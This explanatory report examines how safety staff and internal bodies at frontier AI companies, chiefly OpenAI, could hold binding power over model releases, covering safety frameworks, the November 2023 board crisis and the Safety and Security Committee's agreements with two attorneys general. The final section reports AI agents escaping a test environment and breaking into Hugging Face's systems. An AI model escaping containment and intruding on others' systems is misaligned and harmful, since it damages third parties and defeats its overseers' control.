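# How AI safety staff and internal safety bodies can gain a binding say over releases at AI companies

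## Who decides on a release, and what makes a say in it binding

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Each employs safety staff, who test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and design safeguards against misuse. For each new model, someone has to decide whether to release it to customers or use it inside the company, and on what conditions. Safety staff supply much of the evidence for this deployment decision but rarely make it.

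Many companies have put the procedure in writing. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which set rules for testing models and deciding which safeguards a release needs. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that twelve companies had kept the promise and six had not.

### The chain of decision at three companies

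OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most explicit of the three. Under the framework, staff run automated tests on every covered model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report describes the planned protections and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reviews this evidence. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. The CEO, or a person the CEO designates, then "can approve or reject" the recommendation.

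An appendix on decision-making gives the CEO or a designee the final go/no-go decision. That person also accepts any remaining risk and may decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". The CEO or designee also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board itself may reverse a decision.

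That text dates from April 2025 and appears still to govern. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, refers readers to the same appendix for the details of deployment governance. In August 2026, the company was preparing a new version of the April 2025 text, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The one small sign of change is in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post that describes a safety review before each stage from research to public release. It says the review's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, whereas the 2025 text gave the group a review of every deployment in scope. Perhaps "may" is just loose wording in a blog post, but read literally it makes consultation optional.

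At Anthropic, a safety officer took part in release decisions, at least on paper. Under version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a 2025 text replaced in February 2026, test reports went to the CEO and to a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions". The two then shared their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Stelling and colleagues examined this version and could not tell whether the officer was one of the decision-makers or one of the people who advise and challenge them.

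Google DeepMind discloses the least about who decides on a release. Stelling and colleagues found a reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review updates to the framework, but no indication of whether those bodies advise or oversee. The reference also doesn't identify who approves a model for release.

### Advice, power and standing

An advisory role gives a person or body the right to be heard before a decision, but the decision-maker may ignore the advice. A binding power lets its holder stop, delay or set conditions on a decision, and the decision-maker cannot lawfully ignore it. Standing is the recognised right to take part in a decision, or to go to a court, arbitrator or regulator about it. This matters because a decision-maker can ignore a rule that nobody has standing to enforce, much as it can ignore advice.

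One can judge whether a say over a release is binding by asking who holds the power, which decisions it covers, who can enforce it, and who can take it away.

The CEO picks the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The group is responsible for deployments that could plausibly reach one of the framework's danger thresholds and that existing safeguards don't cover. It also has the minor power to decide, in doubtful cases, whether a model falls under the framework. Enforcement is weak. Any employee can report a suspected violation internally and request a summary of the group's recommendation, subject to limits for sensitive material, but outsiders have no right to complain. The group makes recommendations on releases and on amendments to the framework, but leadership decides on both, so leadership can amend the framework to remove the group's role. It can also leave the framework unchanged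 and reorganise the staff who work on it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes.

### An objection on the eve of a release

Suppose a safety lead concludes, the day before a release, that the safeguards against misuse do not work. She tells the CEO that the release must wait, but the CEO wants to go ahead. In each version of this case below, her evidence is equally good, and only the authority behind her objection changes.

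Suppose first that a safety lead's say over releases rests on custom. Executives have always waited for her team's approval, but nobody wrote that down. If the CEO breaks with the custom, she can argue, rally colleagues or resign. Those responses can hurt a company, and the custom may hold for years because of them. But the CEO is free to accept that harm and release anyway, and no court will intervene.

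If a company's safety framework requires the safety lead's signature, overriding her becomes a visible breach that directors or journalists can ask about. But the company wrote the rule and can change it at any time. Softer policy statements bind even less. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached "Critical" capability, the higher of its two thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the first model to reach that level, but the framework it linked to was still the April 2025 version. OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than made a promise. It broke no law by missing it, and no outsider had standing to hold the company to it.

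If a safety employee's contract requires her signature before a release, a release over her objection is a breach, and she can bring a claim. She is likely to win money months later rather than stop the release, because courts seldom order an employer to run its business as one employee's contract provides. Most American employees also work "at will", which means that the employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid, so the contract would have to protect her job as well as her right to sign off. A collective agreement between the company and a union gives stronger protection, because the right survives her departure and the company cannot change the terms alone while the agreement runs.

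A company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, ranks above any decision by the CEO or by the board of directors, which oversees the business and hires and fires the CEO. If the charter barred any release without a safety committee's consent, the CEO would have no authority to proceed, and a court could block the release at short notice if asked. Ordinarily, directors and shareholders can ask a court to do this, but employees cannot unless they are also directors or shareholders. Changing a charter usually takes a board resolution and a shareholder vote, which is slow unless a few people control the votes.

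Without such a clause, she has to rely on the directors' general duties to inform themselves, act in good faith and put the company's interests ahead of their own. Courts rarely second-guess an honest, informed decision. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This requirement gives her limited help, because a board that weighed the danger and released anyway has probably met it. In Delaware, whose law governs both companies, only shareholders with at least 2 per cent of the stock can sue over how directors balanced those interests, though a smaller stake may be enough at a listed company. Her best option may be to get a memo to the directors, because they cannot then claim ignorance.

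A statute is the only basis for a binding say that the company cannot amend. If the law made a safety officer's certificate a condition of release, the company could not lawfully release without one, a regulator could act, and only the legislature could remove the requirement. Few AI statutes come close to this. A law that protects disclosures of danger may save the safety lead's job, but it does not stop the release. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. This approach also holds a company to whatever decision process it chose, and OpenAI's process gives the CEO the final say within management.

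### Three things called arbitration

Several of these routes involve arbitration, a word that covers three unrelated institutions. One is Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, a state body that rules on union recognition, meaning whether an employer must accept that a union bargains for a defined group of staff. The committee could give the safety lead's colleagues a union to negotiate for them, but it does not rule on releases.

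Grievance arbitration applies after a union and an employer have signed a collective agreement. Either side can take an alleged breach to an arbitrator, a private judge whose ruling binds both. If the agreement included a clause on safety review, the arbitrator could order the company to honour it.

An individual arbitration clause is different, and it mostly serves the employer. It is a term in one employee's contract that sends her claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court, often in confidence. If the company dismissed the safety lead, she might win compensation in arbitration long after the model went on sale, without the public learning of the case.

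### What two studies found about internal governance

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher first scored governance, another scored the remaining subjects, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. The median for governance was 20 per cent, but a company that combined the best governance provisions from all twelve frameworks would have scored 75 per cent. This gap was wider than in any other area.

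The scores for the three companies differ a good deal from one criterion to the next:

| Provision in the framework | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol for go/no-go decisions | 75% | 75% | 50% or more |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Function that challenges management | 50% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Risk committee of the board | 90% | 25% | 10% or less |
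| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 10% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| All governance criteria | 35% | 49% | 12% |

These figures measure what companies have written, and the researchers acknowledge that practice may be better or worse. They cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without publishing the evaluation results that its framework had promised. A body can also score highly without any power to stop a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group earned 90 per cent as an advisory committee, the highest score of the twelve, although the company's written policy lets the CEO decide without it. The table therefore does not rank how much say safety staff have.

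*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), the other study, covers the area where seven of the twelve companies scored zero. It does not score companies itself, but uses professional auditing standards and the research literature to set out the choices a developer would face: what to audit, whether to use employees or outside firms, how often to audit, and what access to secrets to give auditors. An internal auditor reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work is under review. The paper distinguishes audits of the model itself, of the surrounding technical systems, and of governance. Model audits are expensive and go out of date as attack techniques change. Governance audits cover release gates, escalation routes and the controls on overriding them, and the paper rates them as the cheapest kind and the slowest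 to go out of date.

Audits also interfere least with releases, which is both an advantage and a weakness. An auditor can tell the board that the CEO overrode the advisory group twice last year, but it is up to the board to stop a third override. Timing weakens the check further. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about three releases that had already happened. They also discuss quarterly and continuous audits, which would create more friction for the teams under review.

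### The case against a veto

One serious objection to giving the safety lead a veto over releases is that it changes what management looks for when it fills the post. A fair comparison is therefore between the adviser a company would appoint today and the different, perhaps more accommodating, person it would appoint if the post came with a veto.

A veto can prevent less harm than advice if management chooses an easygoing person to hold it. Suppose, for illustration, that ten planned releases are dangerous. An adviser who spots eight of them and persuades management half the time stops four. A veto-holder who spots only three stops three, but one who spots five stops more than the adviser. A veto therefore prevents more harm only when the share of dangers its holder would notice and act on is greater than the share the adviser would notice multiplied by the fraction of the time the adviser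 persuades management.

No published study has measured either quantity. The rate of persuasion may not hold steady, since advice is presumably easiest to ignore when a release is worth the most money, and those may be the releases that matter. Advisers can be selected too, since a CEO who tires of their objections can decline to reappoint them. Still, the objection is strong wherever management fills the post. If OpenAI gave its advisory group a veto and changed nothing else, the CEO would still choose the members every year. The objection is much weaker when somebody else fills the post and management cannot remove the holder.

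## OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and management could not remove the directors. Most directors held no shares in the business. On 17 November, four of them dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within five days, and three of the four were leaving the board.

### Five days

OpenAI's parent was a nonprofit with six directors. On Friday 17 November, four of them removed Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board and dismissed Altman as CEO. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The board's stated reason that day was that Altman "was not consistently candid in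 his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim CEO. They expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he quit within hours.

Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed the directors to resign and bring Altman back. The directors refused, and on Sunday night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, promised jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them.

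On Monday a letter to the board circulated among staff, its signatories saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), which relied on people with direct knowledge. The Associated Press, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), counted signatures from a majority of the 770 but could not confirm that every signatory worked at OpenAI. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

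The other three directors still held out on Monday night. On Tuesday the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman wrote to the company afterwards that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

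### The directors' legal power

OpenAI had set up a for-profit business in 2019 to raise more money than donations could supply, but it kept the nonprofit in charge. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes the structure. The main business was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the firm and limited partners only supply money. The nonprofit owned the general partner, which also managed a further subsidiary in which Microsoft held 49 per cent. The nonprofit's board therefore controlled every layer below it, however much others had invested.

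The directors owed their duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purpose, which was to develop AI that benefits the public. Investors and employees had signed agreements accepting that this purpose came before profit, even if they lost their own stakes. One agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". These terms help to explain how the board could have told executives, as the signatories of the staff letter alleged, that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Directors of an ordinary company could hardly defend that position, but directors of this charity could if they honestly believed that the mission would fare better without the company.

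The board also had legal power over releases. It could have ordered management to delay a model and replaced a chief executive who refused.

Altman's dismissal took effect at once, so nobody had to go to court to enforce it. Protecting the mission afterwards was harder. Delaware's attorney general had the most direct authority to act, but Aprill and colleagues describe the state as "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits. They think ousted directors might have been able to sue the remaining ones, but found it unclear whether anyone else had standing. An employee who thought the board or Altman had betrayed the mission therefore had no obvious way to sue.

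No shareholders could vote the directors out. Without a court order, the directors could lose power only by giving it up, so their opponents had to persuade or frighten them into leaving. The nonprofit still controlled OpenAI after the company changed its legal form in October 2025, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025).

### Why the directors gave way

The directors could lawfully have ignored the staff letter. They would have kept legal control of the company but lost almost everyone who knew how to build its models. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, wrote that there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" unless Altman and Brockman came back.

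Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. The signatories could move together, under the same leaders, to a company that already supplied OpenAI's hardware, instead of each having to find a job alone while wondering how many colleagues would really go. Other employers wanted them too. The Irish Times reported that Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries, and that an investor described rivals as "crawling all over" the staff.

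Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing to let staff sell some of their existing shares at a price that valued the business at $80 billion to $90 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Thrive Capital, the investment firm leading the purchase, was also leading the investors' effort to bring him back.

These circumstances meant that employees risked little by signing the letter. If it worked, the sale could go ahead and nobody would have to leave. Leaving would have cost them far more, since shares in an emptied company would be worth little, whatever Microsoft paid in salaries. If the directors had held firm, many signatories might have stayed. On Monday the directors were prepared to take that chance, according to a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations, though they would have lost the company if the signatories had left.

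The thin public explanation made all this worse. The board accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no example, so employees had to decide whether to back him without being able to check the accusation. Altman testified in 2026 that the directors had told him little more than that (Quartz, 2026). Even Shear, whom the board had just appointed, threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

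### What the review and the trial added

Altman's return came with a promise of an outside review. Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw it, and in December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself (OODAloop, 2024).

The lawyers traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman. They concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also criticised the board for acting in haste, without making a full inquiry, warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. When the review ended, Altman rejoined the board, and OpenAI set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors.

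Altman's dismissal did not concern a specific release, and the lawyers who reviewed it found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. The two directors who commissioned the review owed their seats to the settlement with Altman, and outsiders cannot check the summary against the full report. But Toner, who had lost her seat, had already written in November 2023 that the board had not acted out of a desire to slow OpenAI's work.

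Safety was still part of the background. Aprill and colleagues cite a New York Times report that some directors thought Altman was too focused on expansion. They also argue that a board has to know what its chief executive is doing before it can judge whether he serves the mission. That argument is a reason to take the directors' complaint seriously, but the dismissal was still not a dispute over a model. The episode also does not show how staff would have reacted to an order to delay one. A delay of a few months would presumably have threatened the share sale less than losing the chief executive did.

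More evidence about the directors' complaint emerged in 2026, when a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk went to trial. Musk had sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission, and the trial opened in April in a federal court in Oakland, California (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). According to RTÉ, Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors, but Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* says only that he had been thinking about his concerns for that long. He confirmed that he had sent the board a memo in 2023. CBS News reported that the memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Toner testified that no single event had caused the dismissal and described a pattern involving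 Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight.

In recorded testimony, Murati also complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The jury found for OpenAI in May because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whose account of the dismissal was right.

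The testimony shows that the directors had more evidence than they made public. Publishing Sutskever's memo might have exposed colleagues who had confided in him, which could explain the board's silence. Publishing it might also have changed some employees' minds before they signed.

### Two readings of the staff letter

These events may show that AI company staff already hold decisive power when they act together. The timing gives this some support. Investors had been pressing the directors since the weekend without success, and the board gave way about a day after the letter began to circulate. The staff needed no union, contract or lawsuit. They had skills that OpenAI could not quickly replace and another employer ready to take them.

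A narrower reading is that staff hold such power only when using it suits their own finances and the company's investors. In November 2023 these interests aligned almost perfectly. Staff wanted their share sale, Thrive and other investors wanted Altman back, and Microsoft was willing to hire everyone. Senior managers were on the same side. According to the staff letter, as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, the leadership team had itself suggested that the board resign. Aprill and colleagues remark that the letter might have meant more if the signatories had had no stake in OpenAI's valuation.

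This narrower reading combines two independent claims, that money may have led people to sign and that investors' backing may have made the signatures effective.

The evidence on motive is mixed. Sutskever helped to dismiss Altman even though he worked for the company. By 2026 he estimated his stake in it at about $7 billion, ABC7 News reported. He testified that he later signed the letter to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Murati doubted Altman's honesty, yet she worked for his return while she was interim chief. For these two at least, supporting his return did not mean trusting him, and a wish to save the company could explain their support as well as money could. An analysis by the firm Live Data, cited by Sherwood News, found that only 41 of 702 signatories, or about 6 per cent, had left by September 2024. This does not settle the question of motive, because both people who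 loved their work and people waiting for their shares to rise would have stayed.

Comparing employees who could sell shares with recent recruits who had none to sell would give better evidence of motive. If both groups signed the letter equally readily, money explains less. The final count helps little, because only 23 people did not sign, but the order in which names appeared on Monday might be useful. The most useful evidence on the employees' leverage would be an account from D'Angelo, McCauley or Toner of what changed the board's mind between Monday night and Tuesday. The board may have feared mass resignations, or it may have feared lawsuits and a hostile Microsoft. Some investors were exploring legal action on Monday, so the timing of the board's reversal fits both explanations.

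Safety staff would be unwise to rely on the November letter as a precedent, because its signatories were not opposing a release that investors wanted. If safety staff objected to a profitable model, the managers and investors who sided with the signatories in 2023 would probably oppose them, and they would start with far fewer people than the 747 who signed. The offers from rival firms suggest that they could still find work without their investors' support, but rivals mostly recruit people one at a time, and a company can survive that. A pledge to resign together could get them to leave as a group, though they might have to keep it without a company like Microsoft offering to hire them all.

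## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors of its nonprofit parent, can delay or halt the release of a model, so a safety objection there need not rest on a threat to resign. In 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring, and it promised both of them that the committee would keep this power.

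### How the committee gained its power

The board formed the committee in May 2024, six months after Altman's return. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. The other directors on it were Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony (OpenAI, 2024). Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. OpenAI's chief scientist and its heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security also had seats.

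The committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety practices, and in September 2024 the board adopted its recommendation to make the committee more independent. Altman left the committee. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee could, "along with the full board", delay a release until the company had dealt with the safety concerns.

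The employees lost their seats on the committee in the same reorganisation. In the summer of 2024 the committee included the head of preparedness but could only advise. By the autumn it could delay a release, but its four members were all directors, and OpenAI said only that they would have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety teams. One argument for leaving employees out is that someone the CEO can dismiss is badly placed to overrule him. But without seats, safety staff have to persuade part-time directors who may know much less about the model than they do.

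The announcement also left unclear whether the committee could delay a release alone or only with the rest of the board. The board had defined the committee's authority in a resolution dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI's partnership structure survived the 2023 crisis and lasted until 2025. It capped investors' returns, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional company that could raise capital more easily.

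In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that would run its own affairs. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with a charitable programme in health care, education and science. It would have had no control over the company, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a comparison by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the change. Without that control, a committee of the nonprofit's board could not have stopped a release.

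The attorneys general could object to OpenAI's restructuring because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, in OpenAI's case all of humanity. California's attorney general protects charitable assets held in the state. In May 2025, OpenAI changed course and agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), this followed "engagement and prompting" by Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. After months of negotiation over the terms, OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" it.

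The business is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. The nonprofit received 26 per cent of the company's ordinary shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, but its control comes from a separate class of stock, Class N. While the nonprofit holds these shares, its board alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The other shareholders can remove directors too, but they need two-thirds of the votes and cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit then chooses the replacements.

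So the nonprofit went from managing the business to choosing the people who oversee it. In most matters, the company's directors no longer have to put the nonprofit's mission before profit and may balance it against shareholders' interests. But on safety and security issues, the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

Suppose delaying a model by three months would cost the company $2 billion in revenue. A director of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that loss against the danger. An OpenAI director may not consider the loss to shareholders when deciding a safety question. She could still argue that a prompt release serves the mission, since OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI widely is one of the better ways to make it safe, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public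 by building AI* (2026) notes. She might also argue that the revenue would pay for safety research. A director who wants to release a model can therefore usually find a permitted reason, and a court would struggle to show whether that was her actual reason.

### What the California memorandum requires

OpenAI's promises to California are in a 28-clause memorandum of understanding between its nonprofit and the California Attorney General (2025). In return, Attorney General Bonta agreed in clause 22 not to object to the restructuring, provided that the information OpenAI had given him was complete and accurate.

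The committee's strongest power is in Clause 11, which says it "has and will continue to have" authority to require safeguards, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Unlike the September 2024 announcement, the clause does not mention the full board. It also goes further than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which does not mention any committee power to stop a release.

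Clause 9 adds a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. Other clauses protect the structure on which these powers depend. How much warning the attorney general gets of a change varies a good deal:

| Subject | What OpenAI promised | Notice to the attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a release (clause 11) | The committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Advance notice of material changes, with no set period |
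| Approval right (clause 9) | The committee has a contractual right of approval over safety and security actions | A copy of the contract and of material amendments, "promptly" |
| Mission-only duty (clause 8) | The company's charter bars directors from weighing shareholders' interests in safety matters | No specific provision |
| Control of the company's board (clauses 2 and 19) | The nonprofit alone appoints directors while it holds Class N shares | 21 days before the nonprofit consents to a change |
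| The company's mission (clauses 3, 7 and 19) | It matches the nonprofit's, and the nonprofit must approve amendments | 21 days before the nonprofit consents to a change |

The commitments are binding in the sense that OpenAI cannot withdraw from them on its own. Clause 27 requires both parties' written consent to end the memorandum, and clause 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to decide what to order. The nonprofit is OpenAI's party to the agreement, and it has to secure the company's compliance through the contract, the charter and its power over the company's board.

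Notice gives Bonta time to object, and to sue if OpenAI goes ahead, but it doesn't give him a veto. The 21-day period begins only when he has all the material facts, and he can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine them.

The committee's own authority has weaker protection. If the nonprofit's board decided to turn the committee back into an advisory body, it would have to tell Bonta beforehand, but perhaps only the day before. Bonta could argue that the change itself broke the promise that the committee "will continue to have" its authority. OpenAI could reply that a duty to announce changes implies that it may make some. Both readings are plausible, and no court has ruled on the question. The nonprofit's board could also give up the nonprofit's Class N shares, on which its control depends, but doing so would probably count as a change of control and require the 21 days' notice.

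Delaware obtained much the same commitments in a separate Statement of No Objection, including the power to halt releases and advance notice of significant changes in governance. OpenAI therefore has to satisfy two enforcers. Delaware may prove less passive than it seemed in 2023. Not For Private Gain quotes Jennings as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

OpenAI's staff have no rights under the California memorandum. It mentions employees only as a benefit to the state's economy, as a resource the nonprofit may borrow, and as people who cannot count as independent directors. A safety lead who believes the committee is about to approve a dangerous model cannot demand a hearing or ask the court to enforce clause 11. Kolter must receive whatever safety information the company's board receives, but the safety lead has no right to add to it. She could take her evidence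 to the attorney general, whose office meets senior people at the company at least quarterly and could ask them about it, but he would decide whether to act.

### Two formal requests for delay

For some time nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had ever used its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the agreements largely confirmed authority which the committee already had. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential, according to SecurityWeek's *Who is Zico Kolter?*

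In May 2026, he testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions it had also delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review, and that it had met no pushback.

This is the best public evidence that an internal safety body at a leading AI company has held up releases. The two delays are also some evidence against a criticism made at the time of the restructuring, when Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) claims more broadly that the leading AI companies put financial interest ahead of mission whenever the two conflict, whatever their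 legal structure. A delay that cost OpenAI a lot of money would count against this claim, but Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted, and they may have cost very little.

The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Management may accept that the committee has the last word, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management could easily tolerate. Kolter spoke of requests, but clause 11 lets the committee require a halt, a difference that will matter the first time management refuses.

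The requests for information may be the more important part of his testimony. A company can launch a model without giving an adviser the data they ask for, but if the release needs the committee's approval, the company has to produce the data or wait. The committee can therefore slow a release without a confrontation and without finding that the model is dangerous.

### Staff, overlapping boards and an undefined scope

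Not For Private Gain (2026), a September 2026 follow-up by the coalition that had analysed the restructuring, assessed the agreements point by point. It rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases because of Kolter's testimony. Its five authors work for two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and are not neutral. One of them, Nathan Calvin of Encode, received a subpoena from OpenAI at his home during the Musk litigation. Still, most of their criticisms rest on public documents, and some of the most important are about OpenAI withholding information.

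They found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the nonprofit's announced hires work on grants and general operations. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description fits poorly with the power of the nonprofit's committee to overrule the company on safety.

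Clause 13 of the memorandum offers a remedy by requiring the company to provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requests for its mission. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. This gives the nonprofit a right to ask for help, which it may not have used. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical review, goes too far in claiming that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly. Borrowed employees would still have careers at the company they were checking, so the committee might do better to hire its own staff.

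The second criticism concerns the boards. When the Not For Private Gain coalition wrote, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board. The coalition counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo's company Quora, for example, is a major OpenAI customer through its chatbot platform, Poe. The nonprofit itself gains if the company grows quickly, because it will receive additional shares if the company's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

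The overlap between the boards is less damaging in law than it first appears. On safety and security, the charter requires the company's board to consider only the mission, so directors owe the same duty on both boards. A director who follows that rule has no conflict to resolve. But people find it hard to set aside what they know about revenue, and someone must first decide whether a question is about safety. Once directors classify a decision as commercial, they may weigh shareholders' interests and the committee's approval right no longer applies.

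That makes the third criticism the most serious. OpenAI hasn't explained publicly what it counts as "safety and security". Holding back a model that could help someone build a weapon plainly qualifies. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a contract with the military, a cut in computing power for safety research, or the company's internal use of a new model before anyone outside has tested it. The answers may be in the contract between the nonprofit and the company or in the board's resolution of September 2024. California is entitled to a copy of the contract, but employees and the public cannot read either document.

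OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to these criticisms.

### The Hugging Face breach and the state's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

The committee's part in the events before the breach is unknown. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cyber tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these warnings, or about the earlier failures to contain the agents.

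None of these decisions was about releasing a model. The harm came from the testing, so a committee that reviews test results before a launch would have had no occasion to intervene. The OpenAI committee's written remit covers such cases, since clause 9 includes the company's safety processes for "model development and deployment". But a release is the only decision that clause 11 expressly allows it to halt. It could presumably require stricter containment as a safeguard if it learned of the problem in time, but nothing in the memorandum obliges the company to report an incident to it within a set period. Kolter's right to information depends largely on what the company's board receives, so a warning that never reached the board might not have reached him.

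OpenAI said in July that the committee would oversee its investigation of the breach. That is within the committee's role, but if its members did know of the warnings, they would be examining their own conduct. By September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's request for his view, according to the Ukrainian-language summary *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

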